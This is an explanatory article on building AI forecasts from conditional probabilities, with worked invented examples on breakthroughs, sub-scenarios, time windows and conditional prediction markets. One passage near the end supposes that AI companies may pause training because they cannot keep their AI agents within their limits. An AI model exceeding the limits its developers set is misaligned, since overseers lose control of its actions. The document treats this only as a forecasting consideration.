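# Combining conditional probabilities over AI scenarios into one forecast

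## The parts of a combined forecast and the arithmetic that joins them

A combined forecast is a probability for some outcome, calculated from probabilities for smaller events. Suppose the question is whether AI will push American economic growth above 10% in a single year, a rate last reached during the Second World War. Few people can answer that well by intuition, but it may be easier to say how likely a particular advance in AI is, who would control the resulting system, and how likely such growth would be in each case. The forecaster then multiplies and adds these probabilities to get one number.

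Engineers were combining the probabilities of smaller events into one forecast long before AI forecasters did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into a total. One of its tools was the event tree, which starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator either succeeds or fails. An AI forecast can have the same structure, starting from an advance in AI. Its foundations are much weaker, though, because the classical methods assume that people can list in advance the ways a system can fail. As Jackson and colleagues point out, that assumption suits a reactor far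 better than a general-purpose AI system.

Forecasters join the parts in two ways. A *split* multiplies the outcome's probability in each alternative scenario by the probability of that scenario, then adds the results. A *chain* multiplies the probabilities of successive stages that must all happen for the outcome to occur. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the existential risk from power-seeking AI is a chain of six premises. Many forecasts combine splits and chains.

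### Probability as a degree of belief

The year 2032 will come only once, so a 40% probability that some AI system exists by then cannot be a frequency in any ordinary sense. It is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident a particular person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the classic way to pin such a number down, which is through betting. Someone's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person at 40% thinks 40 dollars a fair price, on either side of the deal, for a ticket that pays 100 dollars. (Strictly, the stakes should be in utility, since a dollar matters more to a pauper than to a billionaire.)

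Two well-informed people can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake, but each person's probabilities must follow certain rules. A probability lies between 0 and 1, something certain has probability 1, and when two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. A set of probabilities that obeys these rules is *coherent*. The rules do not fix the starting numbers, so a forecaster can be coherent and still be very wrong about AI.

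### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The *joint probability* of A and B is the probability that both happen. The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. The standard definition is a ratio:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

In a set of 1,000 imagined futures, where likelier kinds of future appear more often, P(A|B) is the fraction of the futures with B that also contain A. It is also the fair price, in dollars, of a ticket that pays $1 if both A and B happen and is refunded if B doesn't happen.

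A high P(A|B) does not mean that B causes A. Futures with a very capable AI system by 2032 probably also have more spending on chips and power stations, and some of their economic growth would come from that spending. A government deciding whether to bring about B needs to know what its action would change, and P(A|B) may be a poor guide to that.

Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B). Doing the same again with a third event gives the chain rule:

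P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Each factor is conditional on everything before it, and there can be any number of stages. Their order doesn't change the answer, though most people find it easier to go forward in time.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a three-stage chain from Wisakanto and colleagues for the probability of a harmful scenario. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. Conditioning the last factor on misuse alone is consistent with the chain rule, because nobody can misuse a capability that doesn't exist.

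Forecasters can drop the conditions only when the events are *independent*, meaning that one event happening does not change the probability of the other. Successive stages of an AI scenario are rarely independent. In a cyberattack, for example, success at a late stage depends on success at the earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues criticize some simpler models of cyber risk for treating their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

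### Scenarios, partitions and the law of total probability

The word "scenario" has had more than one meaning. Herman Kahn, who started scenario work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, used it to mean a hypothetical sequence of events, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009). Corporate planners at General Electric and Shell later used it to mean an alternative state of the world at some date, however it came about. The arithmetic works for either meaning, as long as people can tell afterwards whether the scenario came true.

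A *partition* is a set of scenarios of which exactly one will come true. In a forecast about AI, the partition often has two levels. The upper level is the *breakthrough*, a defined advance in AI that either happens by a certain date or doesn't. The lower level is the *sub-scenarios*, the alternative ways things could go if the breakthrough happens. A sub-scenario's *share* is its probability given the breakthrough, and the shares sum to 100%. Forecasters usually need a *residual scenario*, "anything else", to cover the possibilities they haven't thought of.

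The rule for adding over a partition is the law of total probability:

P(Y) = sum of P(S) × P(Y|S), taken over every scenario S in the partition.

If Y happens, it happens with exactly one scenario S, so P(Y) is the sum of the joint probabilities P(S and Y). Each of these equals P(S) × P(Y|S) by the definition of conditional probability, so a split is a sum of short chains.

P(Y) is also a weighted average of the P(Y|S) values, so any total above the highest of them or below the lowest is wrong. If learning that the breakthrough had happened would raise a forecaster's probability for Y, learning that it hadn't must lower that probability, so a forecaster who would become more confident either way has incoherent numbers.

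### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are there to show the arithmetic, and nobody should read them as a forecast.

Let B be the breakthrough that an AI system exists by 2032 that completes months-long research projects unaided, and let P(B) be 40%. Let Y be US economic growth above 10% in at least one year up to 2040. The forecaster divides B into four sub-scenarios, with these probabilities given B: the system is available to many firms (50%), one or two firms hold it (30%), governments restrict it (15%), or anything else happens (5%). The forecaster puts the probability of Y at 30% if many firms have the system, 20% if one or two firms hold it, 5% if governments restrict it, 10% in the remaining case, and 1% without B.

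The first step is to stay inside the futures where B happens:

P(Y|B) = (50% × 30%) + (30% × 20%) + (15% × 5%) + (5% × 10%)
= 15% + 6% + 0.75% + 0.5%
= 22.25%.

The next step brings back the futures where it doesn't:

P(Y) = (40% × 22.25%) + (60% × 1%) = 8.9% + 0.6% = 9.5%.

The same total comes from running along each branch separately and adding at the end.

| Branch | Probability of the branch | Probability of Y in that branch | Joint probability |
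|---|---|---|---|
| B, many firms have the system | 40% × 50% = 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| B, one or two firms hold it | 40% × 30% = 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| B, governments restrict it | 40% × 15% = 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| B, anything else | 40% × 5% = 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| No B by 2032 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.5% |

Each row multiplies a chain of probabilities. In the top row, P(B) × P(many firms|B) × P(Y|B and many firms) = 40% × 50% × 30% = 6%. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, B happens in 400, and 89 of those contain the growth. B does not happen in the other 600, and 6 of those contain the growth, for a total of 95.

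The table also shows how much the direction of a conditional probability matters. P(Y|B) is 22.25%, while P(B|Y), the probability that the breakthrough happened given that the growth did, is 8.9 / 9.5, or about 94%. Someone can consistently believe that explosive growth would almost certainly need such a system and that the system would probably not produce it.

The table also shows the error from assuming B and Y are independent. Multiplying P(B) by the overall P(Y) gives 40% × 9.5% = 3.8% for the probability that both happen, but the correct figure is 8.9%, more than twice as high.

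### Two slips on the same numbers

The 22.25% is the probability of Y if the breakthrough happens, and it is more than double the forecaster's overall probability of Y. A forecaster can easily omit that condition and quote 22% as the forecast, because most of the effort went into the four sub-scenarios and 22.25% is the sum at the end of that work.

A forecaster who bet at these incoherent probabilities could be made to lose money whatever happened. Suppose the forecaster is willing to trade at 22% for Y, and also at the table's figures of 8.9% for Y with the breakthrough and 0.6% for Y without it. An opponent sells the forecaster a 100-dollar ticket on Y for 22 dollars, then buys two 100-dollar tickets from the forecaster, one on Y with the breakthrough for 8.90 dollars and one on Y without it for 60 cents. If Y happens, the forecaster collects 100 dollars on the first ticket and pays out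 100 dollars on one of the other two. If Y doesn't happen, none of the tickets pays out. Either way, the forecaster loses 12.50 dollars. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem behind it, which says that a person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their betting prices break the rules of probability.

The other mistake is to leave out the no-breakthrough branch. The forecaster remembers to multiply by P(B), gets 40% × 22.25% = 8.9%, and stops, which treats P(Y) without the breakthrough as zero. In this example the error is only 0.6 percentage points, because P(Y) without the breakthrough is set at 1%. That figure may be too low. "No breakthrough" here means no breakthrough *by 2032*, so the branch includes futures where the same system arrives in 2034 and has six years to affect growth before the deadline. A forecaster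 who accounts for those futures might say 6%. The branch then contributes 3.6 points to a correct total of 12.5%, and leaving it out loses more than a quarter of that total.

*AlphaBet (2026)*, on forecasting agents built from language models, includes advice to compute chained conditionals and mixtures of scenarios explicitly instead of mentally. Doing these calculations in code helps prevent multiplication errors, but it doesn't add a branch that the forecaster left out.

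### Why people build forecasts from parts

The alternative is a *direct estimate*, a single probability for the outcome as a whole. This is quicker, and it isn't obvious that combining conditional probabilities is more accurate, which is an empirical question. But people have other reasons for combining them.

Splitting a forecast into parts shows the reasoning behind it. A critic can find little to dispute in the figure 9.5% alone, but can challenge the judgment in the table above that government restriction would cut the chance of explosive growth to a sixth of its level under wide availability (5% against 30%). Millett, who ran more than 100 scenario projects for companies and governments, found that asking for probabilities pushed people to explain judgments they would otherwise have left unspoken.

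Splitting a forecast into parts also shows where people disagree. Imagine a second forecaster who arrives at 9.5% too, but with P(B) at 80% and P(Y|B) at about 11.6%. The two totals match, but the first forecaster doubts that the system will come, while the second expects it but doubts that it will do much for growth. They would react quite differently to news that it had arrived. Murray and colleagues list locating disagreement as one reason to quantify AI risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century, to try to find the reasons.

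Forecasters can identify where they disagree and still not reach agreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. They attribute part of the disagreement to differing definitions, which a careful statement of B would remove. They say much of it remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data.

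Finally, different people can supply different parts. An engineer may have a useful view on P(B) but not on growth rates, and an economist the reverse. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this division of labor. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), asking which events would shift their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. So mostly experts proposed the conditions, and generalists supplied the numbers. But the experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so when the two groups valued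 different questions, the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from expertise or prior attitudes.

The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, ran a similar workshop. The organizers described four possible states of the world in 2030, and subject experts and professional forecasters assessed them.

### Planners who decline to give probabilities

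Much scenario planning uses no probabilities. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), American scenario work came to emphasize probability, but Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, who built up the practice at Royal Dutch Shell, avoided probabilistic forecasts and mainly required scenarios to be plausible. Their approach became dominant; the article cites a U.S. government report that traced about 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed to Shell's process.

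One of Wack's colleagues remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Millett collects planners' reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. Once scenarios have probabilities, managers treat the most likely one as a prediction and stop preparing for the others, although an unlikely scenario may matter most. The numbers also look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Teams that can agree on which scenarios are plausible can rarely agree on how probable they are, so asking for numbers makes it harder for them to work together.

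Another objection is that the law of total probability needs a complete list of mutually exclusive scenarios, but over several decades the most important possibilities may be ones that nobody has imagined. Adding a residual "anything else" scenario completes the list, but the forecaster must still estimate how likely Y is in that scenario, and it is hard to see what the estimate could be based on. The residual has a probability of only 2% in the invented example, so it hardly affects the result, but its probability might be much higher in a forecast that runs to 2100.

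Millett thinks planners should use probabilities where their organization has the time and a suitable culture. He argues that managers never treat all scenarios equally but drift towards those they find interesting or would like to see, and that assigning probabilities makes them consider a likely scenario they dislike. His evidence comes from his own consulting practice, not from a test, and much of that practice used a probabilistic method he helped develop. The method was a form of cross-impact analysis, which *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes as breaking an issue into contributing events and asking experts how likely they are, with attention to how the events affect one another. In the version Millett used, experts gave starting probabilities to the possible outcomes of up to 24 factors, and software then raised or lowered each probability in light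 of the others.

How much it matters that planners refuse to assign probabilities depends on what the scenarios are for. A company can test whether its plan would survive each of four futures without weighting them. But a government dividing a fixed budget between preparing for explosive growth and preparing for a pandemic needs some idea of how likely each is. Sarma and colleagues lean towards the planners. They say policymakers should treat AGI forecasts the way defense staffs treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible and consequential without waiting for agreement on the odds. Yet they also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under a different investment policy.

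Shell's planners made some use of probability. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes one scenario from 1972 in which oil supply kept pace with demand and the company could carry on as before. His team called it "three-miracles" because it required three extremely unlikely things at once. One was success in exploration. Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any single oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces together. The joint probability is the product of a chain of probabilities, one for each province. Three independent provinces at 30% each would give 2.7%, and the figure would be higher if success in one province made success in the next more likely. Wack used the scenario's improbability to persuade managers to stop expecting business as usual. He describes the rival family of scenarios, in which oil supply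 broke down, as the most likely outcome, but gives no number that a colleague could dispute.

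## Defining the breakthrough and the scenarios that follow it

Before assigning any probabilities, a forecaster should write down exactly what event each one refers to. The phrases in the invented example ("governments restrict it", "one or two firms hold it") are too vague to bet on. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI safety evaluations often rest on undocumented assumptions, so nobody can check what a claim of safety covers. Their workbook has assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A forecaster should document a split into scenarios in the same way, and it is easiest to start with the outcome and work backwards.

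### The outcome and its date

"US economic growth above 10% in at least one year up to 2040" leaves open whether a quarterly rate counts. In the third quarter of 2020, US output grew at an annualized rate of more than 30% because businesses were reopening after the pandemic lockdowns. A better version would specify growth in real GDP from one calendar year to the next, as reported in the first official estimate. A 12% recovery from a 15% slump would still count. To exclude recoveries, a forecaster can require output to exceed its previous peak by 10%.

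The outcome must also be distinct from the breakthrough. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people lump together as AGI: a capability exists somewhere, firms put it to use, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a forecast about growth, the breakthrough should be the existence of the capability, and the outcome should be the economic change. Some forecasters define "transformative AI" as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. If that is the breakthrough, P(Y|B) is close to 100% by definition, and all the difficulty is in estimating P(B).

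### A breakthrough that a judge could rule on

A good definition lets anyone with access to the public record tell, on the day after the deadline, whether the breakthrough happened. Many popular definitions don't meet this standard. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning an AI such that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This vividly describes a level of ability, but no company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to guess what it would prefer.

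The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A judge could apply this definition much more easily, though testing every occupation would take a huge amount of work, and the institute instead asked whether most of its panelists will one day agree that AGI exists. A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and gives no limit on cost. Beating the best lawyer is harder than beating nine lawyers in ten, so the two definitions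 could easily be met at different dates.

Metaculus is more precise, using lists of tests. It has separate questions on the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older wording of the weaker question, lists the criteria for a weakly general system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on another forecasting site, lists the criteria for a general one. Both require a single unified system to pass every test.

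| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to; 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | At least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question set |
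| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems |
| Median date on Metaculus in 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians for the two definitions are more than three years apart, and the choice of definition can affect a combined forecast more than that gap suggests. If the breakthrough must happen by the end of 2027, P(B) is above 50% with the weaker definition and below 25% with the stronger one, though people casually call both AGI. P(Y|B) should change too, since the stronger system, which can follow instructions and build things with its hands, could do more of the economy's work. So P(B) and P(Y|B) have to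 use the same definition. A forecaster who takes P(B) from the weaker question but imagines the stronger system when judging the effect on growth will get a total that is too high.

Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that match or exceed people at their work and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor.

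A system can fail to meet a list of tests for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Under the older wording of the weaker question, a system qualifies only if its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. A developer might build a system that designs new drugs but never test whether it can assemble a model Ferrari. Both questions therefore also accept a credible statement from the developers that a system meets the criteria, and a vote of the question's author and two AI experts settles disputes. Naming the judges in advance is worth copying because no wording will cover every case.

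Separately defined milestones can also be hard to combine. Metaculus forecasters give a median of 28 months between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. These forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, because medians don't generally add up, far fewer people answered the question about the gap, and a superintelligent program might lack the robotic abilities that the general AI definition requires. But a chain of forecasts that assumes the three milestones must come in order of impressiveness would be unreliable.

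### Sub-scenarios without overlaps or gaps

The invented example had four sub-scenarios: the system is available to many firms (50%), one or two firms hold it (30%), governments restrict it (15%), and something else happens (5%). As worded, these overlap. If a government licensed two firms to use the system and banned everyone else from using it, both the second and third sub-scenarios would be true.

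Suppose that 10% of the futures with the breakthrough are like this, and that the forecaster, estimating each scenario separately, counts them under both headings. The share for "one or two firms" becomes 40%, and the shares add up to 110%. P(Y|B) rises from 22.25% to 24.25% because the calculation includes those futures twice. The forecaster can spot the mistake here because the total exceeds 100%. But scaling all the shares down to total 100% would hide the overlap without removing it, and would also reduce the shares that were correct.

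Another overlap is easier to miss. If one company owns the system and sells access to everybody, is it "available to many firms", or does one firm "hold" it? The way to settle such cases is to replace the list with questions that a judge answers in a fixed order, on a fixed date, stopping at the first yes:

1. Does a government forbid most firms to use the system? If so, the scenario is "governments restrict it".
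2. Can firms in general buy or download it? If so, it is "available to many firms".
3. Do one or two firms have it for their own use? If so, "one or two firms hold it".
4. If every answer is no, the scenario is "anything else".

Every future now gets exactly one label. The two licensed firms fall under government restriction, and the company that sells to everybody falls under wide availability. The order in which the labels are tested is a choice, and a different order would change each label's share. The date on which a future is labeled also matters, because a system that one firm holds in January may be on sale everywhere by December. One year after the breakthrough would be a reasonable date.

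The residual scenario now includes some recognizable cases, such as a military laboratory keeping the system for itself or a developer withdrawing it after an accident, along with possibilities nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues think this category matters more for AI than for ordinary machinery, because an AI system can fail in ways that no engineer anticipated. They advise leaving ample room for unforeseen possibilities.

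A forecaster who leaves the residual out still makes an assumption about it. If the other shares stay at 50%, 30% and 15%, P(Y|B) comes to 21.75%, which is correct only if the growth is impossible in the missing 5% of futures. If the forecaster scales the shares up to fill 100%, the result is 22.9%, which is correct only if the growth is as likely in the missing futures as it is on average in the others. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter if the residual were 30%. The named scenarios, in the same proportions, would then contribute 16 percentage points, and the total could be anywhere from 16% to 46%, depending on how likely the growth is in the futures nobody described.

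How finely to divide the list is partly a matter of taste, although the number of scenarios can distort the probabilities people assign. Two scenarios are worth separating only if the outcome is more likely in one than in the other. Splitting "one or two firms hold it" into American and Chinese firms makes sense if the forecaster thinks the firms' nationality affects American growth. Otherwise, the split adds two numbers to estimate without changing the overall forecast.

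### Time windows that fit together

Every part of the forecast needs dates, and the dates have to be compatible. In the example, the breakthrough must happen by 2032, the judge picks the sub-scenario a year after the breakthrough, and the growth must come by 2040. A system that arrives in 2027 has thirteen years to produce the growth, while one that arrives in 2032 has eight. P(Y|B) is an average over these arrival dates, so a forecaster who moves the breakthrough deadline back to 2036 needs to re-estimate P(Y|B) as well as raise P(B).

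Borrowed forecasts often cover a window that moves with the date of the breakthrough. In a Metaculus series about the world "five years after AGI", one question has a median forecast of 7.41% for the world's real annual GDP growth. If AGI came in 2038, that question would concern 2043, which is too late for an outcome with a 2040 deadline. The figure is also for average growth worldwide, whereas the example needs the best single year in the United States. It may still be useful as background, but it can't go into the split as it stands.

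### Conditions that stay with the answer

If a forecaster assumes a condition and never averages over whether it holds, the result remains conditional on it. That condition is easily dropped when the result is reported. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute also asked when this would happen *if it happens*, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The heading above these results omits the condition and refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

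To get an overall probability for each year, multiply by 80%:

| AGI by | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50% / 80% = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall median is 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is about 40%. A forecast that used AGI by 2050 as its breakthrough and set P(B) at 50% rather than 40% would overstate that branch's contribution by a quarter.

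These overall figures are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians over the whole panel and may come from different people. For example, three panelists might give 60%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100 and, respectively, 80%, 30% and 50% for its arrival by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 48%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. Calculating the discrepancy for the real panel would require the individual answers. A panelist who gave AGI before 2100 less than a 50% chance would have no overall median year in this century, though they could still name a conditional one.

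The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its dates. In August 2026 it announced that its forecasts assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. It admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who compares that date with a later forecast can't be certain that both are forecasts of the same thing.

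OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Progress is then no longer going as fast as it could, so the condition, read literally, has failed. That seems too strict for a delay of a few weeks. A usable condition needs a tolerance, for example that caution and regulation together delay the leading company by no more than three months. Without one, a forecaster whose date passes uneventfully can always point to some pause and say that the forecast never applied.

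Even with a tolerance, a forecaster still has to decide which delays to count. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, thinks it plausible that progress towards the automated coder will become "alignment bottlenecked", meaning that it will be held back by the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He treats this as one of the technical influences on the date. If a company stops training because it can't keep its AI agents within their limits, it may have met this bottleneck, in which case the pause is part of the fastest feasible path. The pause is a departure from that path if the company could have continued safely but stopped out of caution. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which of these happened.

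To get an overall probability, the forecaster has to add the slowdown back in as a scenario. Assuming no slowdown, Halstead gives a 60% probability that the automated coder arrives by January 2030, down from the 70% that the project's model produced. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious slowdown has a 50% chance of happening and would reduce the probability to 30%. The overall probability is then (50% × 60%) + (50% × 30%) = 45%. The project chose not to make this adjustment because it considers the conditional date more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns are. That is a reasonable choice for people who study the technology, but a pension fund or a ministry that wants to know what will actually happen needs the overall probability.

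### Learning that a breakthrough happened and making it happen

P(Y|B) is the probability of outcome Y after *learning* that breakthrough B happened. It can differ a lot from the probability of Y after someone *makes* B happen, because an early breakthrough is also evidence about the conditions that led to it.

The invented example can show the size of the difference. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, progress in AI is cheap, and adding more computing power to existing methods is enough. In the other it is hard, and needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Out of 1,000 imagined futures:

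| Kind of world | Futures | Futures with the breakthrough by 2032 | Probability of Y with the breakthrough | Probability of Y without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is cheap | 500 | 350 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Progress is hard | 500 | 50 | 3% | 0.5% |

These numbers give the same forecast as before. The breakthrough happens in 400 futures, and 89 of those contain the growth, so P(Y|B) is 22.25%. P(Y) is 9.5%. But 350 of those 400 futures come from the world of cheap progress, where better and cheaper systems soon follow the first one.

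Suppose that a government starts a crash program that is certain to produce the system by 2032, and that the system has the same effect on growth as one that arrived without the program in the same kind of world. The program can't change which kind of world it is. Explosive growth then happens in 25% of the 500 cheap futures and 3% of the 500 hard ones, which is 140 in all, or 14%. The program would therefore raise the chance of explosive growth by 4.5 percentage points, but an official who read the 22.25% as the result of building the system would expect a rise of almost 13 points.

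A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and use a causal estimate in an ordinary forecast. Asked for P(Y|B), they may picture adding the system to today's economy, with everything else unchanged, and answer 14%. That is a sensible estimate of the system's effect, but the law of total probability requires the probability of Y after learning that B has happened. Using 14% instead of 22.25%, with 1% for the branch without the breakthrough, lowers the total from 9.5% to 6.2%. It may help to imagine reading in a 2032 newspaper that the system exists, and then to ask what else must have been happening.

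Some conditional surveys are plainly about what we could learn from a development. In a pilot by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted the acceleration of AI progress and its effects on society, conditional on several hypothetical developments (METR 2025). METR wanted to know how to interpret the results of its evaluations, and for that purpose forecasters should treat a development as evidence. Policymakers usually want to know what an action would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking about alternative policies, but this helps only if respondents treat the policy as a cause.

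The same ambiguity is behind a dispute in 2025 and 2026 over conditional prediction markets. These markets trade the refundable ticket described earlier, so a bet counts only if the condition comes true. Supporters of futarchy, a proposal to let such markets guide government, want officials to choose the policy under which a good outcome has the higher price. That works only if the difference in price between policies reflects what the policies cause.

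Metaculus forecasters' median launch date for a national AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project is February 2028. In a hypothetical pair of conditional markets, traders put the chance of explosive growth at 20% if the government launches the project and 8% if it doesn't. Critics of such markets argue that the 12-point difference is a poor measure of the project's effect, because a government is most likely to launch it after seeing evidence that AGI is close, and growth would be higher in those futures anyway. Traders who understand this will pay more for a bet on explosive growth given a launch, even if they think the project itself is useless, because they get their money back if the government doesn't launch it.

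Defenders reply that the problem depends on how officials decide. If officials know nothing that the traders don't, and commit to following the prices on a set day, the launch reveals nothing new and the prices can be read causally. This is correct, but a government weighing a national AGI project would have classified briefings and private talks with the companies, and would be very unlikely to bind itself to a market price. A lottery would be more reliable. Officials would promise to settle a small, random fraction of decisions by chance, and the market would refund all bets on the others. Decisions made by chance carry no information about the world. A city could do this with bus routes or parking charges, but it is very hard to imagine for a national AGI project. For decisions of that size, a conditional price is therefore mostly evidence about the circumstances in which a government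 would act.

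## Assigning shares to the sub-scenarios

After defining the sub-scenarios, a forecaster has to assign each one a share. Forecasters rarely have enough data to calculate the shares, so they have to rely on judgment. Experiments since the 1970s have shown that such judgments depend partly on how the list of scenarios is written. A careful procedure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### A procedure for one forecaster

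The forecaster first supposes that the breakthrough happened on a particular date, then writes down what else would be likely. For example, if an AI system can complete months-long research projects unaided in March 2031, its developer has probably spent heavily on chips, its rivals are probably not far behind, and governments have probably had years to worry about weaker systems. These conditions affect who ends up with the system, even though they aren't part of the definition of the breakthrough.

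Past cases can also help in assigning the shares. After the Second World War the US government made nuclear technology a state monopoly, and private firms could not own reactors until 1954. It also deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000. But it let almost anyone in the country buy a personal computer. The choice of cases matters a lot, because government restriction is common among military technologies but very unusual for software.

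Suppose the forecaster chooses ten past technologies, of which six became available to many firms, three were held by one or two firms each, one was restricted by governments, and none fell under "anything else". The raw shares are 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, but ten cases are far too few to rule out the last category. A standard fix, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one imaginary case to each category. The shares are then 7/14, 4/14, 2/14 and 1/14, or about 50%, 29%, 14% and 7%.

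With this repair, the shares depend on how the forecaster divides the categories. If the forecaster had kept "many firms" as it was but divided the other three categories into seven, there would be eight imaginary cases instead of four, and the share of "many firms" would be 7/18, or 39%, with the same evidence. With 100 past cases in the same proportions, the two lists would give 59% and 56%, so the list matters less as evidence accumulates. Anyone who starts by treating the members of a list as equally likely has this problem, even if they then do everything correctly.

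After considering past cases, the forecaster compares scenarios two at a time and states the odds, which are easier to think about than a percentage for either scenario. Suppose the forecaster judges the odds to be 5 to 3 that many firms have the system rather than one or two. Suppose also that one or two firms holding it is twice as likely as government restriction, and that restriction is three times as likely as anything else. The four scenarios are then in the ratio 10 : 6 : 3 : 1. Dividing each number by their total, 20, gives 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the shares in the invented example.

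Three comparisons determine the four shares, so the forecaster can use the other three pairs as checks. The odds above imply that "many firms" is 10/3 times as likely as restriction. If the forecaster compares that pair directly and says 2 to 1, at least one of their answers has to change. Suppose they keep the 2 to 1 and drop the claim that one or two firms holding the system is twice as likely as restriction. Restriction then rises from 15% to 22%, and "many firms" falls from 50% to 44%. These changes are large enough to make the check worthwhile, and the forecaster would not have noticed the inconsistency by writing down four percentages that total 100%.

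The forecaster should also write down a share for each scenario without looking at the odds. People who judge scenarios one by one often end up with a total above 100%. If the raw figures are 55%, 35%, 25% and 10%, they add up to 125%, and dividing each by 1.25 gives 44%, 28%, 20% and 8%. Rescaling keeps the ratios between the scenarios, so it is right only if the forecaster overstated all of them in the same proportion. Someone who has just read an alarming article about a government takeover of AI may have overstated only that scenario, and in that case should revise that number instead.

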